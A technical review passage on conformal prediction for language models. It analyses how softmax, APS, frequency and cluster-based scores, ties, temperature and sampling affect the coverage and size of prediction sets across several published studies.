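Ye and colleagues compared softmax and deterministic APS on language models in 2024. Their models, mostly with 6 to 14 billion parameters, are now outdated, but the results show how much the definition of a score can matter. They used 10,000 questions per task and a 90% coverage target. Two of the six options, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never correct, so a model that excluded them and guessed among the other four would need 3.6 answers on average to reach the target.

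The table gives results for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a described event. The figures are averages over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Softmax: coverage | Softmax: set size | APS: coverage | APS: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 91.00% | 91.40% | 1.01 | 99.19% | 3.03 |
| Yi-6B | 76.50% | 89.83% | 1.53 | 94.86% | 2.22 |
| Gemma-7B | 73.58% | 90.57% | 1.79 | 93.70% | 2.29 |
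| Qwen-7B | 63.70% | 89.88% | 2.02 | 93.18% | 2.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.93% | 89.99% | 2.36 | 89.88% | 2.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.66% | 90.32% | 2.58 | 90.68% | 2.86 |
| MPT-7B | 25.50% | 90.19% | 3.60 | 90.06% | 3.60 |

Qwen-14B is the most certain model by set size under the softmax score, but only the sixth most certain under APS. Its APS sets are nearly as large as those of MPT-7B, whose accuracy is at chance level. Ye and colleagues concluded that researchers should average the two scores to measure uncertainty more accurately, and they do so in their main results.

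The coverage columns, however, show that Qwen-14B's APS sets contain the correct answer 99% of the time, far above the 90% target. The excess is smaller for less accurate models and close to zero for the three weakest in the table. A valid score with few ties should give about 90% coverage for every model.

### Refilled empty sets

A step in the pseudocode from Ye and colleagues' paper explains the pattern. For both scores, if an answer set is empty, the algorithm adds the option with the highest probability. Sadinle and colleagues had proposed the same repair for the softmax score. The step cannot reduce coverage, because it only adds answers, but it happens after calibration, so the threshold does not account for it.

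Deterministic APS produces its empty sets on the questions where the model is most confident. Suppose the top probabilities for the easy questions in the worked example range evenly from 0.95 to 0.99, instead of all being 0.97, and the remaining probability is split equally among the other options. The threshold for 90% coverage is then about 0.985. About 13% of the easy questions have a top probability above that threshold, so they get empty sets and account for most of the permitted misses. Their top answers are nearly always correct, so adding those answers to the empty sets raises overall coverage from 90% to about 96.5%.

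Qwen-14B's 99.19% coverage is consistent with this account. If coverage was about 90% before refilling, the inserted answers added about nine percentage points, so at least 9% of the sets must have been empty. Questions on which the model was confident accounted for almost all the allowed errors, which pushed the threshold close to 1 and filled the remaining sets with improbable options. When Ye and colleagues removed the two options that were never correct, Qwen-14B's average set size on HellaSwag across both scores fell from 2.02 to 1.54. Refilled softmax sets average at least one answer, so the APS sets must have shrunk from 3.03 answers to at most 2.08, which means that options such as "I don't know" had made up much of their original size.

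The softmax results also show that empty sets were refilled. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension task, Qwen-14B had an accuracy of 91.52%, softmax coverage of 91.57% and an average set size of 1.00. Refilling ensures that every set contains the model's top answer, so coverage cannot be lower than accuracy. Otherwise, the softmax score would have left some sets empty, and coverage would have been about 90%.

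A user who never wants an empty set can build that requirement into the score before calibrating. APS with u = 0 does this by giving every top answer a score of 0. On HellaSwag, about 91% of Qwen-14B's correct answers would then score 0, so the threshold would be 0 and each set would contain one answer, with coverage of about 91%. The result would be almost the same as with the softmax score. Randomising u would help less if empty sets were still refilled. In the two-question example, random u also sometimes leaves the easy question with an empty set, so refilling raises coverage from 90% to 93.5% and average set size from 1.71 to 1.75.

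Set sizes in this benchmark are therefore comparable only where the two coverages happen to agree:

| Model and task | Softmax: coverage | Softmax: set size | APS: coverage | APS: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 89.99% | 2.36 | 89.88% | 2.59 |
| Qwen-14B, summarisation | 89.63% | 2.26 | 89.79% | 2.47 |
| Gemma-7B, summarisation | 90.81% | 3.17 | 90.60% | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, summarisation | 89.85% | 3.45 | 90.24% | 3.15 |

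In these cases the sizes differ by at most 0.3 answers, and APS gives the smaller sets in two of the four. This does not contradict the theorem that favours the softmax score, because the theorem assumes true probabilities.

The excess coverage also weakens one of the benchmark's main findings, that more accurate models can be less certain. Ye and colleagues illustrate it with four pairs of models in which the more accurate one has the larger sets. In three of the pairs, including Qwen-14B and Yi-6B on HellaSwag, the more accurate model has the smaller sets if we use only the softmax results, where coverage is within about a percentage point of 90% for both models. In the fourth, InternLM-7B still has larger sets than Falcon-7B on summarisation, with 4.43 answers against 3.93.

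### Changing the temperature of the logits

Temperature scaling, which developers use to correct overconfidence, divides every logit by a temperature τ before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Scaling never changes the order of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same, but it can change how the probabilities of answers to different questions rank against each other.

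A temperature of 2 changes the hard question's probabilities from 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to about 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12, and lowers the easy question's top probability from 0.97 to 0.77. The hard question's third answer now has a higher deterministic APS score (0.88) than the easy question's top answer (0.77), whereas before its score was lower. After recalibration, APS keeps two answers on the hard question instead of three, and the average set size falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Coverage falls from 96% to 91%, still above the target. The softmax sets contain one answer on the easy question and two on the hard one at both temperatures.

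As the temperature τ grows, the probabilities of K options all approach 1/K, and a candidate's APS score approaches its rank divided by K, so every question gets nearly the same number of answers. The softmax score still distinguishes between questions, because at high temperatures it orders candidates by how far their logits lie above the question's average logit. As τ approaches 0, the top probability approaches 1. Once the computer rounds it to exactly 1, every option has a deterministic APS score of 1, and a threshold of 1 admits them all.

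Ye and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 10 for one model, InternLM-7B, and recalibrated at each setting. Coverage and set size stayed fairly stable. Using perplexity directly as an estimate of set size, without calibration, gave sets that were too small at low temperatures and needlessly large at high ones. The test supports recalibration, but they averaged the softmax and APS results, so opposite effects on the two scores could cancel out. The test also does not show whether choosing a temperature to make the probabilities more accurate would shrink the sets from either score.

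### An audit of changed settings

The previous experiments use the same temperature for calibration and testing. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (October 2026), Doula and Mühlhäuser examined what happens when the two temperatures differ. They tested eight small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran each model at four temperatures, from 0.5 to 2, and with weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves memory but slightly changes the logits.

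Changing the temperature alone can make a threshold far too strict. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 2 gives a softmax threshold that admits options with a probability of at least 0.17. The prediction set for the hard question then contains three answers. If the user lowers the temperature to 0.5, the options' probabilities become about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01, and the same threshold admits only the first.

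The largest losses were on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions averaging about 9.5 options each. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested the 4-bit models at a temperature of 0.5, first with a threshold calibrated under the same settings and then with the threshold from each of the other eleven combinations of settings. The table averages their results over the eight models, and its last column uses the worst of the eleven thresholds for each model.

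| Score | Same settings: coverage | Same settings: set size | Other settings: coverage | Other settings: set size | Worst settings: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.2% | 7.11 | 63.9% | 4.01 | 50.8% |
| APS | 97.1% | 8.44 | 72.8% | 5.05 | 58.1% |
| RAPS | 95.5% | 8.51 | 87.6% | 7.21 | 79.4% |

Coverage fell with all three scores, by about 26 percentage points for softmax, 24 for APS and 8 for RAPS. RAPS lost the least coverage, but its sets still contained 7.21 answers, and softmax with matching settings achieved higher coverage with slightly smaller sets. The rank penalty probably explains the smaller fall for RAPS. It can raise the threshold above 1, and because the running total of probabilities never exceeds 1, such a threshold always admits the first few ranks, however sharp the probabilities become. The audit used a light penalty, λ = 0.01, a twentieth of the one Boman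 used.

APS and RAPS exceeded the target even when the settings matched. Chance cannot explain 97.1% coverage with 2,500 calibration and 8,000 test questions. Refilling does not seem to be the cause, because some of the audit's softmax sets average fewer than one answer. One possible cause is ties. Another is that the APS and RAPS sets include the answer that takes the running total past the threshold. Boman notes that this convention produces more coverage than intended.

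As in the older benchmark, the excess coverage makes APS look worse than it is. For Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro with matched calibration, softmax sets average 7.22 answers at 90.6% coverage, and APS sets average 8.52 at 97.2%. The audit also applied the softmax score with a more cautious threshold, chosen for each question by estimating which settings had produced its probabilities. This gave 8.43 answers at 96.8% coverage, almost the same as APS. For Phi-3-mini, the cautious softmax threshold gave 7.43 answers at 95.7% coverage, while RAPS gave 8.12 at 95.0%.

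The loss of coverage from mismatched thresholds varied between datasets, and coverage could even exceed the target. With the softmax score, average coverage was 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and stayed within a few points of the target for most models on MobileActions, a set of phone commands. On DBpedia-14, a 14-topic classification task, Qwen2.5-7B had 94.6% coverage at a temperature of 0.5, above the target, but its average over all four test temperatures was 56.7%.

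Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantisation can each cause such failures alone, but their averages do not fully separate the two effects. For example, when they hold the test format at 4 bits, the calibration runs still vary in both format and temperature.

One remedy is to calibrate under every setting that might occur and use the highest threshold. For the 4-bit models at a temperature of 0.5, this restored average softmax coverage on MMLU-Pro to 91.9%, with 7.45 answers per set. The sets grow more if the model may run at any of the four temperatures. Averaged over them, Qwen2.5-7B's sets grew from 6.16 to 8.60 answers, and coverage rose to 97.4%. A user who knows the settings in advance gets smaller sets by recalibrating whenever they change.

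## Sampling frequency when only text is returned

When a service returns only text, a user can still ask the same question many times and count the answers. The frequency score of an answer is one minus its share of the samples:

s(x, y) = 1 − count(y)/N,

where N is the number of samples and count(y) is the number that give answer y. An answer that appears in every sample scores 0, and one that never appears scores 1.

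Dou and colleagues give an example with four options and 16 samples, of which ten say A, four say B, one says C and one says D. The scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.9375 and 0.9375. At a threshold of 0.50, an answer needs at least half the samples, so the set contains only A. At 0.80, it needs at least a fifth, so the set contains A and B. A stricter coverage target means a smaller α and a higher threshold, but Dou and colleagues label 0.50 as the threshold for a small α. With 16 samples, every score is a multiple of 1/16, so calibration would never return 0.80. A threshold of 0.75 would produce the same sets.

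### Why random samples leave coverage valid

The counts depend partly on chance, so another 16 samples might give A twelve times or only seven. Dou and colleagues prove that coverage still holds by treating each question, its correct answer and its samples as a single bundle. If the software draws every question's samples in the same way and independently of the others, the bundles are exchangeable whenever the questions are, so a lucky or unlucky draw is as likely in calibration as in testing.

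Changing the number of samples after calibration breaks the coverage guarantee, as does changing the prompt or temperature. An answer with a probability of 0.10 is missing from 16 samples 19% of the time and from eight samples 43% of the time, so a threshold calibrated with 16 samples no longer guarantees coverage when a user draws only eight. Dou and colleagues also warn that serving software can link the samples for different questions, for example by reusing random seeds, and their proof does not cover that case.

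Dependence among the samples for one question is less serious. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) points out that this dependence makes the counts less informative, which can enlarge the sets, but leaves the questions exchangeable. If every pair of samples has correlation ρ, N samples are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, ten samples are equivalent to about five independent ones.

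The number of samples can vary between questions, as long as the stopping rule depends only on the question and its samples, not on the correct answer. Mouzouni tested a rule that stops once the leading answer is far enough ahead, with a maximum of 20 samples. With GPT-4.1, the rule used an average of between 9.7 and 11.1 samples per question on five benchmarks. Always drawing ten samples gave almost the same coverage and set sizes, so the rule needed no fewer samples than a fixed ten. Mouzouni's reported reduction of about half is relative to the maximum of 20.

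### Ties and excess coverage

With N samples, the score can take only N + 1 values, and many answers therefore have the same score. The threshold is always one of these values, and every candidate that scores exactly at the threshold is included. Suppose a user draws ten samples per question and wants 90% coverage. The correct answer appears at least three times on 88% of questions and at least twice on 93%. A threshold of 0.7, which requires three appearances, would give only 88% coverage, so calibration sets the threshold at 0.8 and coverage is 93%. Every wrong answer that appears exactly twice also enters the sets, but excluding all answers that score 0.8 would reduce coverage to 88%.

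Random tie-breaking lowers coverage to the 90% target and shrinks the sets. The user adds a random number between 0 and 0.1 to every score, during both calibration and testing. Answers that appear three times still rank ahead of answers that appear twice, but the threshold is now about 0.84, which admits 40% of the answers that appear twice. However, the method chooses among tied answers at random, so the choice can differ from one run to the next.

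Dou and colleagues do not randomise, and they describe the effect as "minor set-size inflation". This is fair when few correct answers share the threshold value, but far from true when the threshold reaches 1.

### Why ordering answers takes fewer samples than estimating probabilities

Su and colleagues calculate how many samples a user would need to estimate an answer's probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The formula is

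N ≥ (1.96 / (2 × 0.01))² = 9,604.

This estimate assumes the worst case, a probability of 0.5. About 3,500 samples would be enough for a probability of 0.9, but that is still impractical. Because conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, Su and colleagues propose drawing about 20 or 30 samples instead.

A few dozen samples are enough to identify the most probable answer when the answers' probabilities are far apart. Mouzouni's bound implies that an answer with a probability of 0.7 will be the most frequent of 58 samples at least 99% of the time. In practice, the most frequent answer often stops changing after fewer samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was wrong on 4.6% of questions with either 10 or 20 samples, and on 6.4% with one.

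Answers close to the threshold are harder to order. If an answer to one question has a probability of 0.30 and an answer to another has 0.25, putting them in the right order 95% of the time takes about 430 samples per question. Su and colleagues tested frequency as a substitute for probability with 20 samples from Llama-2-7B on each of 2,000 trivia questions. More frequent answers had higher probabilities on average, but it is hard to tell from an average trend whether 20 samples can separate two answers whose probabilities are close.

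### When the threshold reaches 1

On a multiple-choice question, an option that appears in none of the samples has a score of 1. If the correct option is missing from the samples on more than about a tenth of the calibration questions, a 90% target gives a threshold of 1, and every prediction set contains every option. The same failure can occur when options are missing from a short list of log-probabilities, but it is more likely with sampling, because a list of 20 tokens can include options that are very unlikely to appear in 16 samples.

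Dou and colleagues published results in July 2026 that show how often this happens. Their method, Conformal Cascade, puts a question to a small model first and returns its answer if the answer set contains exactly one option. Otherwise it passes the question to a larger model. They tested pairs of models from four families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, with 16 samples per question at temperature 0.7. The table gives the coverage of the Llama pair (Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B), measured on the answer sets from whichever model gave the final answer.

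| Benchmark | Options | 95% target | 90% target | 80% target | 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 100% | 100% | 80.6% | 70.5% |
| AGI-Eval | 5 | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 4–10 | 100% | 100% | 72.2% | 64.3% |
| MMLU | 4 | 100% | 91.3% | 79.0% | 70.2% |

Coverage of exactly 100% is a bad sign here, because the cascade answered only about 55% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Its sets could contain the correct option for all 8,423 test questions only by including almost every option. At the 90% target, the small model's median set held all ten options on MMLU-Pro and all four on GPQA-Diamond. At a low enough target, the threshold falls below 1 and coverage drops abruptly, by about 19 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. Coverage can then fall somewhat short of the target, as on TruthfulQA, because the paper's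 proof guarantees only that the combined error of two models is at most 2α.

At the 90% target, the small model never produced a single-answer set in 33 of the 72 combinations of model family and benchmark. A threshold below 1 would leave one answer wherever all 16 samples agreed, so the threshold was almost certainly 1 in these cases. Dou and colleagues attribute them to broadly uncertain models that spread their samples over many options. This doesn't explain the cases on benchmarks with few options, because a model guessing evenly among four options would miss the correct one in all 16 samples only 1% of the time.

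The more likely cause is confident error. Phi-3.5-mini never produced a single-answer set on BoolQ, where the only options are yes and no. For the threshold to reach 1 there, the model must have missed the right answer in all 16 samples on about a tenth of the calibration questions. Unreadable responses could contribute, since they count towards no option. With ten options, as on MMLU-Pro, random guessing would miss the correct option in all 16 samples 19% of the time, which is enough to push the threshold to 1.

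Random tie-breaking would make the prediction sets much smaller. Suppose the correct option goes unsampled on 12% of questions and the target coverage is 90%. Without tie-breaking, the set for every four-option question contains all four options. With tie-breaking, each set contains every sampled option and includes each unsampled one with a probability of one in six, which raises coverage from 88% to 90%. When all samples agree, the set then contains 1.5 options on average. The extra options are chosen at random, but the size of the set again depends on whether the samples agree.

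Dou and colleagues state that log-probabilities would give smaller sets at the same α. They infer this from the finer resolution of a continuous score but did not test it, since all their experiments use frequencies. The inference is plausible where the threshold reaches 1, because log-probabilities can rank options that never appear in the samples. Elsewhere, finer scores remove the excess coverage caused by ties, but they shrink the sets further only if they also rank the answers better.

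The paper's main result, higher accuracy than simpler cascades in 49 of the 72 combinations, also needs caution because Dou and colleagues chose the settings for both kinds of cascade by their accuracy on the test questions. They also credit the answer set with filtering out wrong answers after a question reaches the larger model. On hard MMLU-Pro questions, they report that the Llama cascade was right 7.2% of the time, against 3.4% for a majority vote over the same samples. But the most frequent answer always has the lowest frequency score, so every non-empty set contains it. Since the cascade returns the most frequent answer in the set, the filter can change the outcome of the vote only through the way the software breaks ties.

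### Two extra terms in LofreeCP

Instead of breaking ties at random, Su and colleagues try to break them with information from the samples. Their method, LofreeCP, uses the score

s(x, y) = −F(y) + λ₁H(x) − λ₂S(y).

F is the answer's share of the samples. H is the entropy of the samples divided by log N, so it is 0 when all the samples agree and 1 when they all differ. S is the cosine similarity between word vectors for the answer and for the most frequent answer. The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign before the frequency F, so implementations should follow this formula instead.

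The entropy term breaks ties only between answers to different questions. In the example with 16 samples, B appears four times and the normalised entropy is 0.36. On another question, the 16 samples might split evenly among four answers, for an entropy of 0.50. With λ₁ = 0.5, B's score is 0.07 lower than that of an equally frequent answer to the second question, before accounting for similarity.

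The similarity term can break ties within a question, such as that between C and D. If C has a similarity of 0.6 to A and D has 0.1, then λ₂ = 0.2 puts C ahead by 0.10. This assumes that an answer resembling the favourite is more likely to be right. The assumption is weaker in free text, where an answer that closely resembles the favourite may be a paraphrase of it. The term can also reverse the order of frequent answers, because Su and colleagues do not apply it to the favourite itself. With λ₂ = 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9, B would get a lower nonconformity score than A despite having four samples to A's ten.

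One large group of ties remains because the score is −1 whenever all samples agree. In that case, the frequency is 1, the entropy is 0 and the similarity term does not apply. More consistent models have more answers with this score.

Su and colleagues measured the effect of the two terms on TriviaQA, a set of free-text trivia questions, with 20 samples per question. At α = 0.2, frequency alone gave sets of nearly 6.5 answers, and the full score gave 4.27, a reduction of about 34% that the paper understates as "more than 23%". Adding either term alone helped less than adding both.

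The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from better ordering. Frequency alone also had the highest coverage, as expected given its ties, so some of its extra answers only raised coverage above the target. Random tie-breaking would have removed those answers without using entropy or similarity, but Su and colleagues did not test it. They did compare the full method with logit-based scores, which it mostly outperformed.

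To choose the two weights, Su and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 for each, or 1,681 pairs, and compared the pairs on separate validation questions. They used the thresholds from the calibration questions in this comparison, so the weights depended slightly on the calibration data and the coverage guarantee is no longer exact. The effect should be small with 5,000 calibration questions on TriviaQA, and in the main experiment with Llama-2-13B realised coverage was 80.1% against a target of 80%.

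### Number of samples and temperature

More samples give the score more possible values and make the counts less noisy. They also reduce the chance of missing the correct answer, by an amount that depends heavily on that answer's probability. The table shows how often an answer is absent from all the samples.

| Answer's probability | 10 samples | 16 samples | 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 1% | below 0.1% |
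| 0.10 | 35% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 44% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 85% | 67% |

Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 40 nearly always recovers an answer with a probability of 0.10. It does little for an answer with a probability of 0.01, so it will not lower a threshold that confident errors have pushed to 1.

Su and colleagues varied the number of samples from 10 to 40 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B. Sets generally became smaller as the number grew, especially at low error rates, except at α = 0.2, where 15 samples gave larger sets than 10. They suggest that 15 samples brought in more stray answers without ranking them reliably. The possible frequencies also changed from tenths to fifteenths, which could have moved the threshold to a less favourable value.

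Temperature changes how often improbable answers appear. The hard question from the earlier examples has four options, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1. Suppose the third option is correct.

| Temperature | Probability of the third option | Chance that 16 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5% |

A higher temperature makes the correct option more likely to appear at least once in 16 samples, but it also brings the options' probabilities closer together, so the samples rank them less reliably. On free-text questions, it also leads the model to produce more distinct wrong answers, each of which becomes a new candidate. If the model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning too, which makes its effect on the final answer harder to predict.

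The TriviaQA results fit this trade-off. Su and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 with Llama-2-13B and found the smallest sets at 0.75. Sets were larger at 0.5 and tended to grow as the temperature rose above 0.75. The best temperature may differ for multiple-choice questions, where the number of wrong answers is fixed. Dou and colleagues used only a temperature of 0.7, so their results do not show whether more randomness would have kept the threshold below 1.

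### Ranks and cumulative frequencies

Mouzouni proposes using the same counts to score each answer by its frequency rank, with ties within a question broken at random. In the 16-sample example, A has rank 1, B has rank 2, and C and D take ranks 3 and 4 in random order. An answer that appears in no sample has an infinite score.

Ranks are even coarser than frequencies because they don't distinguish a 10–4 split from an 8–7 split. Every question's leading answer has rank 1, so scores tie across questions, and breaking ties within a question doesn't remove those ties. Prediction sets still vary in size because a question whose samples all agree has only one candidate. With GPT-4.1 on MMLU, the threshold was rank 2, but the average set held only 1.11 options.

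A score with so few values can make the threshold unstable. GPT-4.1 nano's most frequent answer is correct on about 90% of GSM8K questions, almost exactly the coverage target. Over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions, Mouzouni found a threshold of rank 1 in 82 splits and rank 2 in the other 18. Whether the user gets sets with a single answer or sets with up to two depends on which questions are used for calibration.

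A second alternative sums the frequencies from the most frequent answer down to the candidate, as the cumulative score does with probabilities. In the example, the scores are 0.625, 0.875, 0.9375 and 1. As with deterministic APS, a confident top answer gets a high nonconformity score, which reaches 1 if the answer appears in every sample. If more than a tenth of the correct answers appear in every sample, a 90% target gives a threshold of 1, and the sets contain every sampled answer unless the score includes a random term.

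Mouzouni compared the rank score, the frequency score and a randomised cumulative score on the same ten samples per question, with a 90% target. These are the results for GSM8K.

| Model | Rank: coverage | Rank: set size | Frequency: coverage | Frequency: set size | Cumulative: coverage | Cumulative: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 1.00 | 91.4% | 1.00 | 90.8% | 1.15 |
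| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.4% | 1.00 | 90.0% | 1.00 | 90.2% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 96.0% | 1.35 | 92.4% | 1.02 | 89.4% | 1.61 |

Mouzouni treats the rank score's higher coverage as an advantage and recommends the score as a practical default. But for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the rank score returned only the most frequent answer every time, so its coverage equaled that answer's accuracy. For GPT-4.1 nano, its coverage exceeded the target by six points, and its sets were a third larger than the frequency score's. The cumulative score gave the largest sets in all three rows without higher coverage, which suggests that its random term added noise to counts that were already coarse.

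The figures in the frequency column are puzzling. GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was correct on 95.6% of questions, but only 91.4% of the frequency sets contained the correct answer. A set that excludes the most frequent answer is empty, so at least 4% of the sets were empty, and the average set size should probably be below 1.00.

The MMLU figures from the same comparison are inconsistent and therefore not usable. Mouzouni reports that the frequency score with GPT-4.1 reached 100% coverage with an average set size of 1.13 options. But on 15.2% of the questions, the correct option was missing from all 20 samples. Sets containing only sampled options could have covered at most 84.8% of the questions, and sets that also included the unsampled options would have held all four options. Coverage for the rank score on MMLU is also given as 83.8% in one place in the paper and about 98% in others.

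### Breaking ties with variation across runs

In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) use the variation in a candidate's score as further evidence. They score every candidate several times, for instance under different paraphrases of the question, and rank the candidates each time. They then calculate how often each candidate is among the top one, the top two and so on. From these shares they derive an r-value, the smallest top fraction of the ranking in which the candidate appears consistently enough. A candidate gets a low r-value only if it ranks near the top consistently across the runs.

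Zeng and colleagues discuss ties that arise when another model rates free-text answers from 0 to 10 and many answers get the same rating. Repeated ratings can separate an answer that always gets a 7 from one that alternates between 4 and 10. Variation across phrasings could similarly separate answers with equal sample counts, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this use. For example, if a user draws four samples under each of four phrasings, an answer that appears once under every phrasing has the same frequency as one that appears four times under a single phrasing.

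Their gains on multiple-choice questions were small. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU and a 95% coverage target, the average prediction set fell from 2.87 to 2.75 options in marketing and from 3.42 to 3.31 in clinical knowledge, two of the subjects where the method helped. In most subjects it performed about as well as averaging the scores over the paraphrases. Their algorithm includes only candidates that score strictly below the threshold. This hardly matters when all scores differ, but if many correct answers share the threshold value, coverage can fall below the target.

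## Semantic clusters for free-text answers

Counting samples works on multiple-choice questions because software can reduce each response to a letter. In free text, the same answer can appear in several wordings. Suppose a user asks a model which planet has the shortest day and samples ten responses. Six name Jupiter, in four wordings: "Jupiter" (twice), "The planet Jupiter" (twice), "It's Jupiter" and "Jupiter, at about ten hours". Three read "Saturn" and one reads "Mercury".

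Six of the ten responses correctly answer "Jupiter", but no wording of it appears more than twice. If the software compares exact strings, "Saturn" has a frequency score of 0.7 and every version of "Jupiter" scores at least 0.8. At a threshold of 0.75, the answer set would contain only "Saturn". Grouping the responses by meaning counts all six "Jupiter" responses together, which lowers Jupiter's score to 0.4, below Saturn's 0.7.

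Stripping articles and punctuation would not help, because the four wordings of the right answer would still differ. Logits do not solve the problem either, because the model divides its probability among the wordings, which makes any one string less probable than the answer itself.

### Two ways to group responses

One method groups two responses together if, given the question, each entails the other. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tests this by querying LLaMA-3-8B twice for each pair, once in each direction. A strict version of the test would separate "Jupiter" from "Jupiter, at about ten hours", because only the longer response entails the other. The paper therefore allows mild asymmetries, where one response adds detail without changing the core meaning. Checking every pair takes 90 queries for ten responses and 2,450 for fifty, although comparing each new response with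 one member of each existing cluster takes fewer.

The method that needs less compute uses a sentence encoder, a small model that turns each text into a vector, and groups responses whose vectors have a cosine similarity above a cut-off. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses a greedy version with a cut-off of 0.7. The first response starts a cluster, and every later response similar enough to it joins. The first response left over starts the next cluster, and so on.

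The clusters can depend on the order of the responses. Suppose the similarity is 0.75 between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.60 between A and C. If A comes first, C ends up alone, but if B comes first, all three form one cluster. This adds noise to the scores but does not invalidate the coverage guarantee, as long as the software treats calibration and test questions the same way.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) instead repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity between their members, until no pair's average reaches 0.65.

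Both versions share a weakness because vectors measure how similar two answers are, not whether they agree. For example, "1912" and "1913" are very similar but rival answers. A similarity cut-off works only if paraphrases are more similar to each other than rival answers are.

### Scores from cluster shares

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of the responses in each cluster, from largest to smallest. The two scores from the previous sections carry over directly:

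cluster score of cluster k = 1 − pₖ

cumulative score of cluster k = p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁ + u × pₖ.

As with APS, u can be random or fixed. Azizi's basic version sets it to 0, so a cluster's score is the total share of the clusters ranked above it. For the ten responses about planets, the scores are:

| Answer | Responses | Best score for a single wording | Cluster score | Cumulative score (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
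| Jupiter | 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Saturn | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Mercury | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The answer set consists of clusters, and the user sees one representative response from each. Frequency scores can still tie after clustering, because with ten responses each cluster's share is a multiple of 0.1.

### ConU

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, add a similarity term to the cluster score. For a sampled response y on a question whose responses form K clusters, their score is

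U(y) = 1 − λF(y) − (1 − λ) × (1/K) × Σₖ S(y, yₖ)F(yₖ).

F(y) is the share of sampled answers that fall in the same cluster as y, yₖ is any answer from cluster k, and S is a similarity computed by a separate model. The experiments use λ = 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight. The similarity term favours answers that resemble the other sampled answers, especially the common ones.

Dividing by K makes the ConU score sensitive to stray responses. If all ten samples agree, there is one cluster and the score is 0. If one response forms a second cluster with a similarity of 0.5 to the first, the majority answer's ConU score rises to 0.31, but it would be only 0.075 without the division by K. The majority answer's cluster score rises from 0 to 0.1. A clustering error that splits off a single paraphrase has the same effect as a real disagreement.

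For each calibration question, Wang and colleagues find the sampled responses that mean the same as the reference answer and take the score of the one most similar to it. They set the threshold from these scores in the usual way, and the answer set for a new question contains every sampled response that scores at or below the threshold. Their proof requires at least one correct response among the samples for every calibration question, and they assume the same for every test question.

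They tested seven models on four sets of questions, with ten sampled responses per question and a target of 90%. The table gives results for three of the models.

| Model | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: set size | MedQA: coverage | MedQA: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 92.18% | 1.03 | 93.70% | 2.15 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.14% | 1.96 | 91.78% | 2.49 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 91.00% | 2.28 | 100.00% | 4.28 |

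Coverage was above 90% in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. With untied scores, many of them would fall slightly below the target by chance, so the sets are probably somewhat larger than necessary. Ties are one possible cause.

Wang and colleagues also returned the lowest-scoring response from each set as a single answer. On three of the datasets, this answer was correct 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points more often than the model's most likely response. The gain comes from the score rather than from conformal calibration, because the threshold can empty a set but cannot change which response scores lowest.

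### SConU

Several of the same researchers developed a successor that screens questions before building their answer sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, compare the model's uncertainty about a new question, measured by the entropy of its output, with its uncertainty about the n calibration questions:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (n + 1).

If only one of 19 calibration questions is as uncertain as the new one, p is 2/20, or 0.10. When p is below a chosen level, the method declines to answer. A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if that question's answer set, calibrated on the other questions, contains the correct answer.

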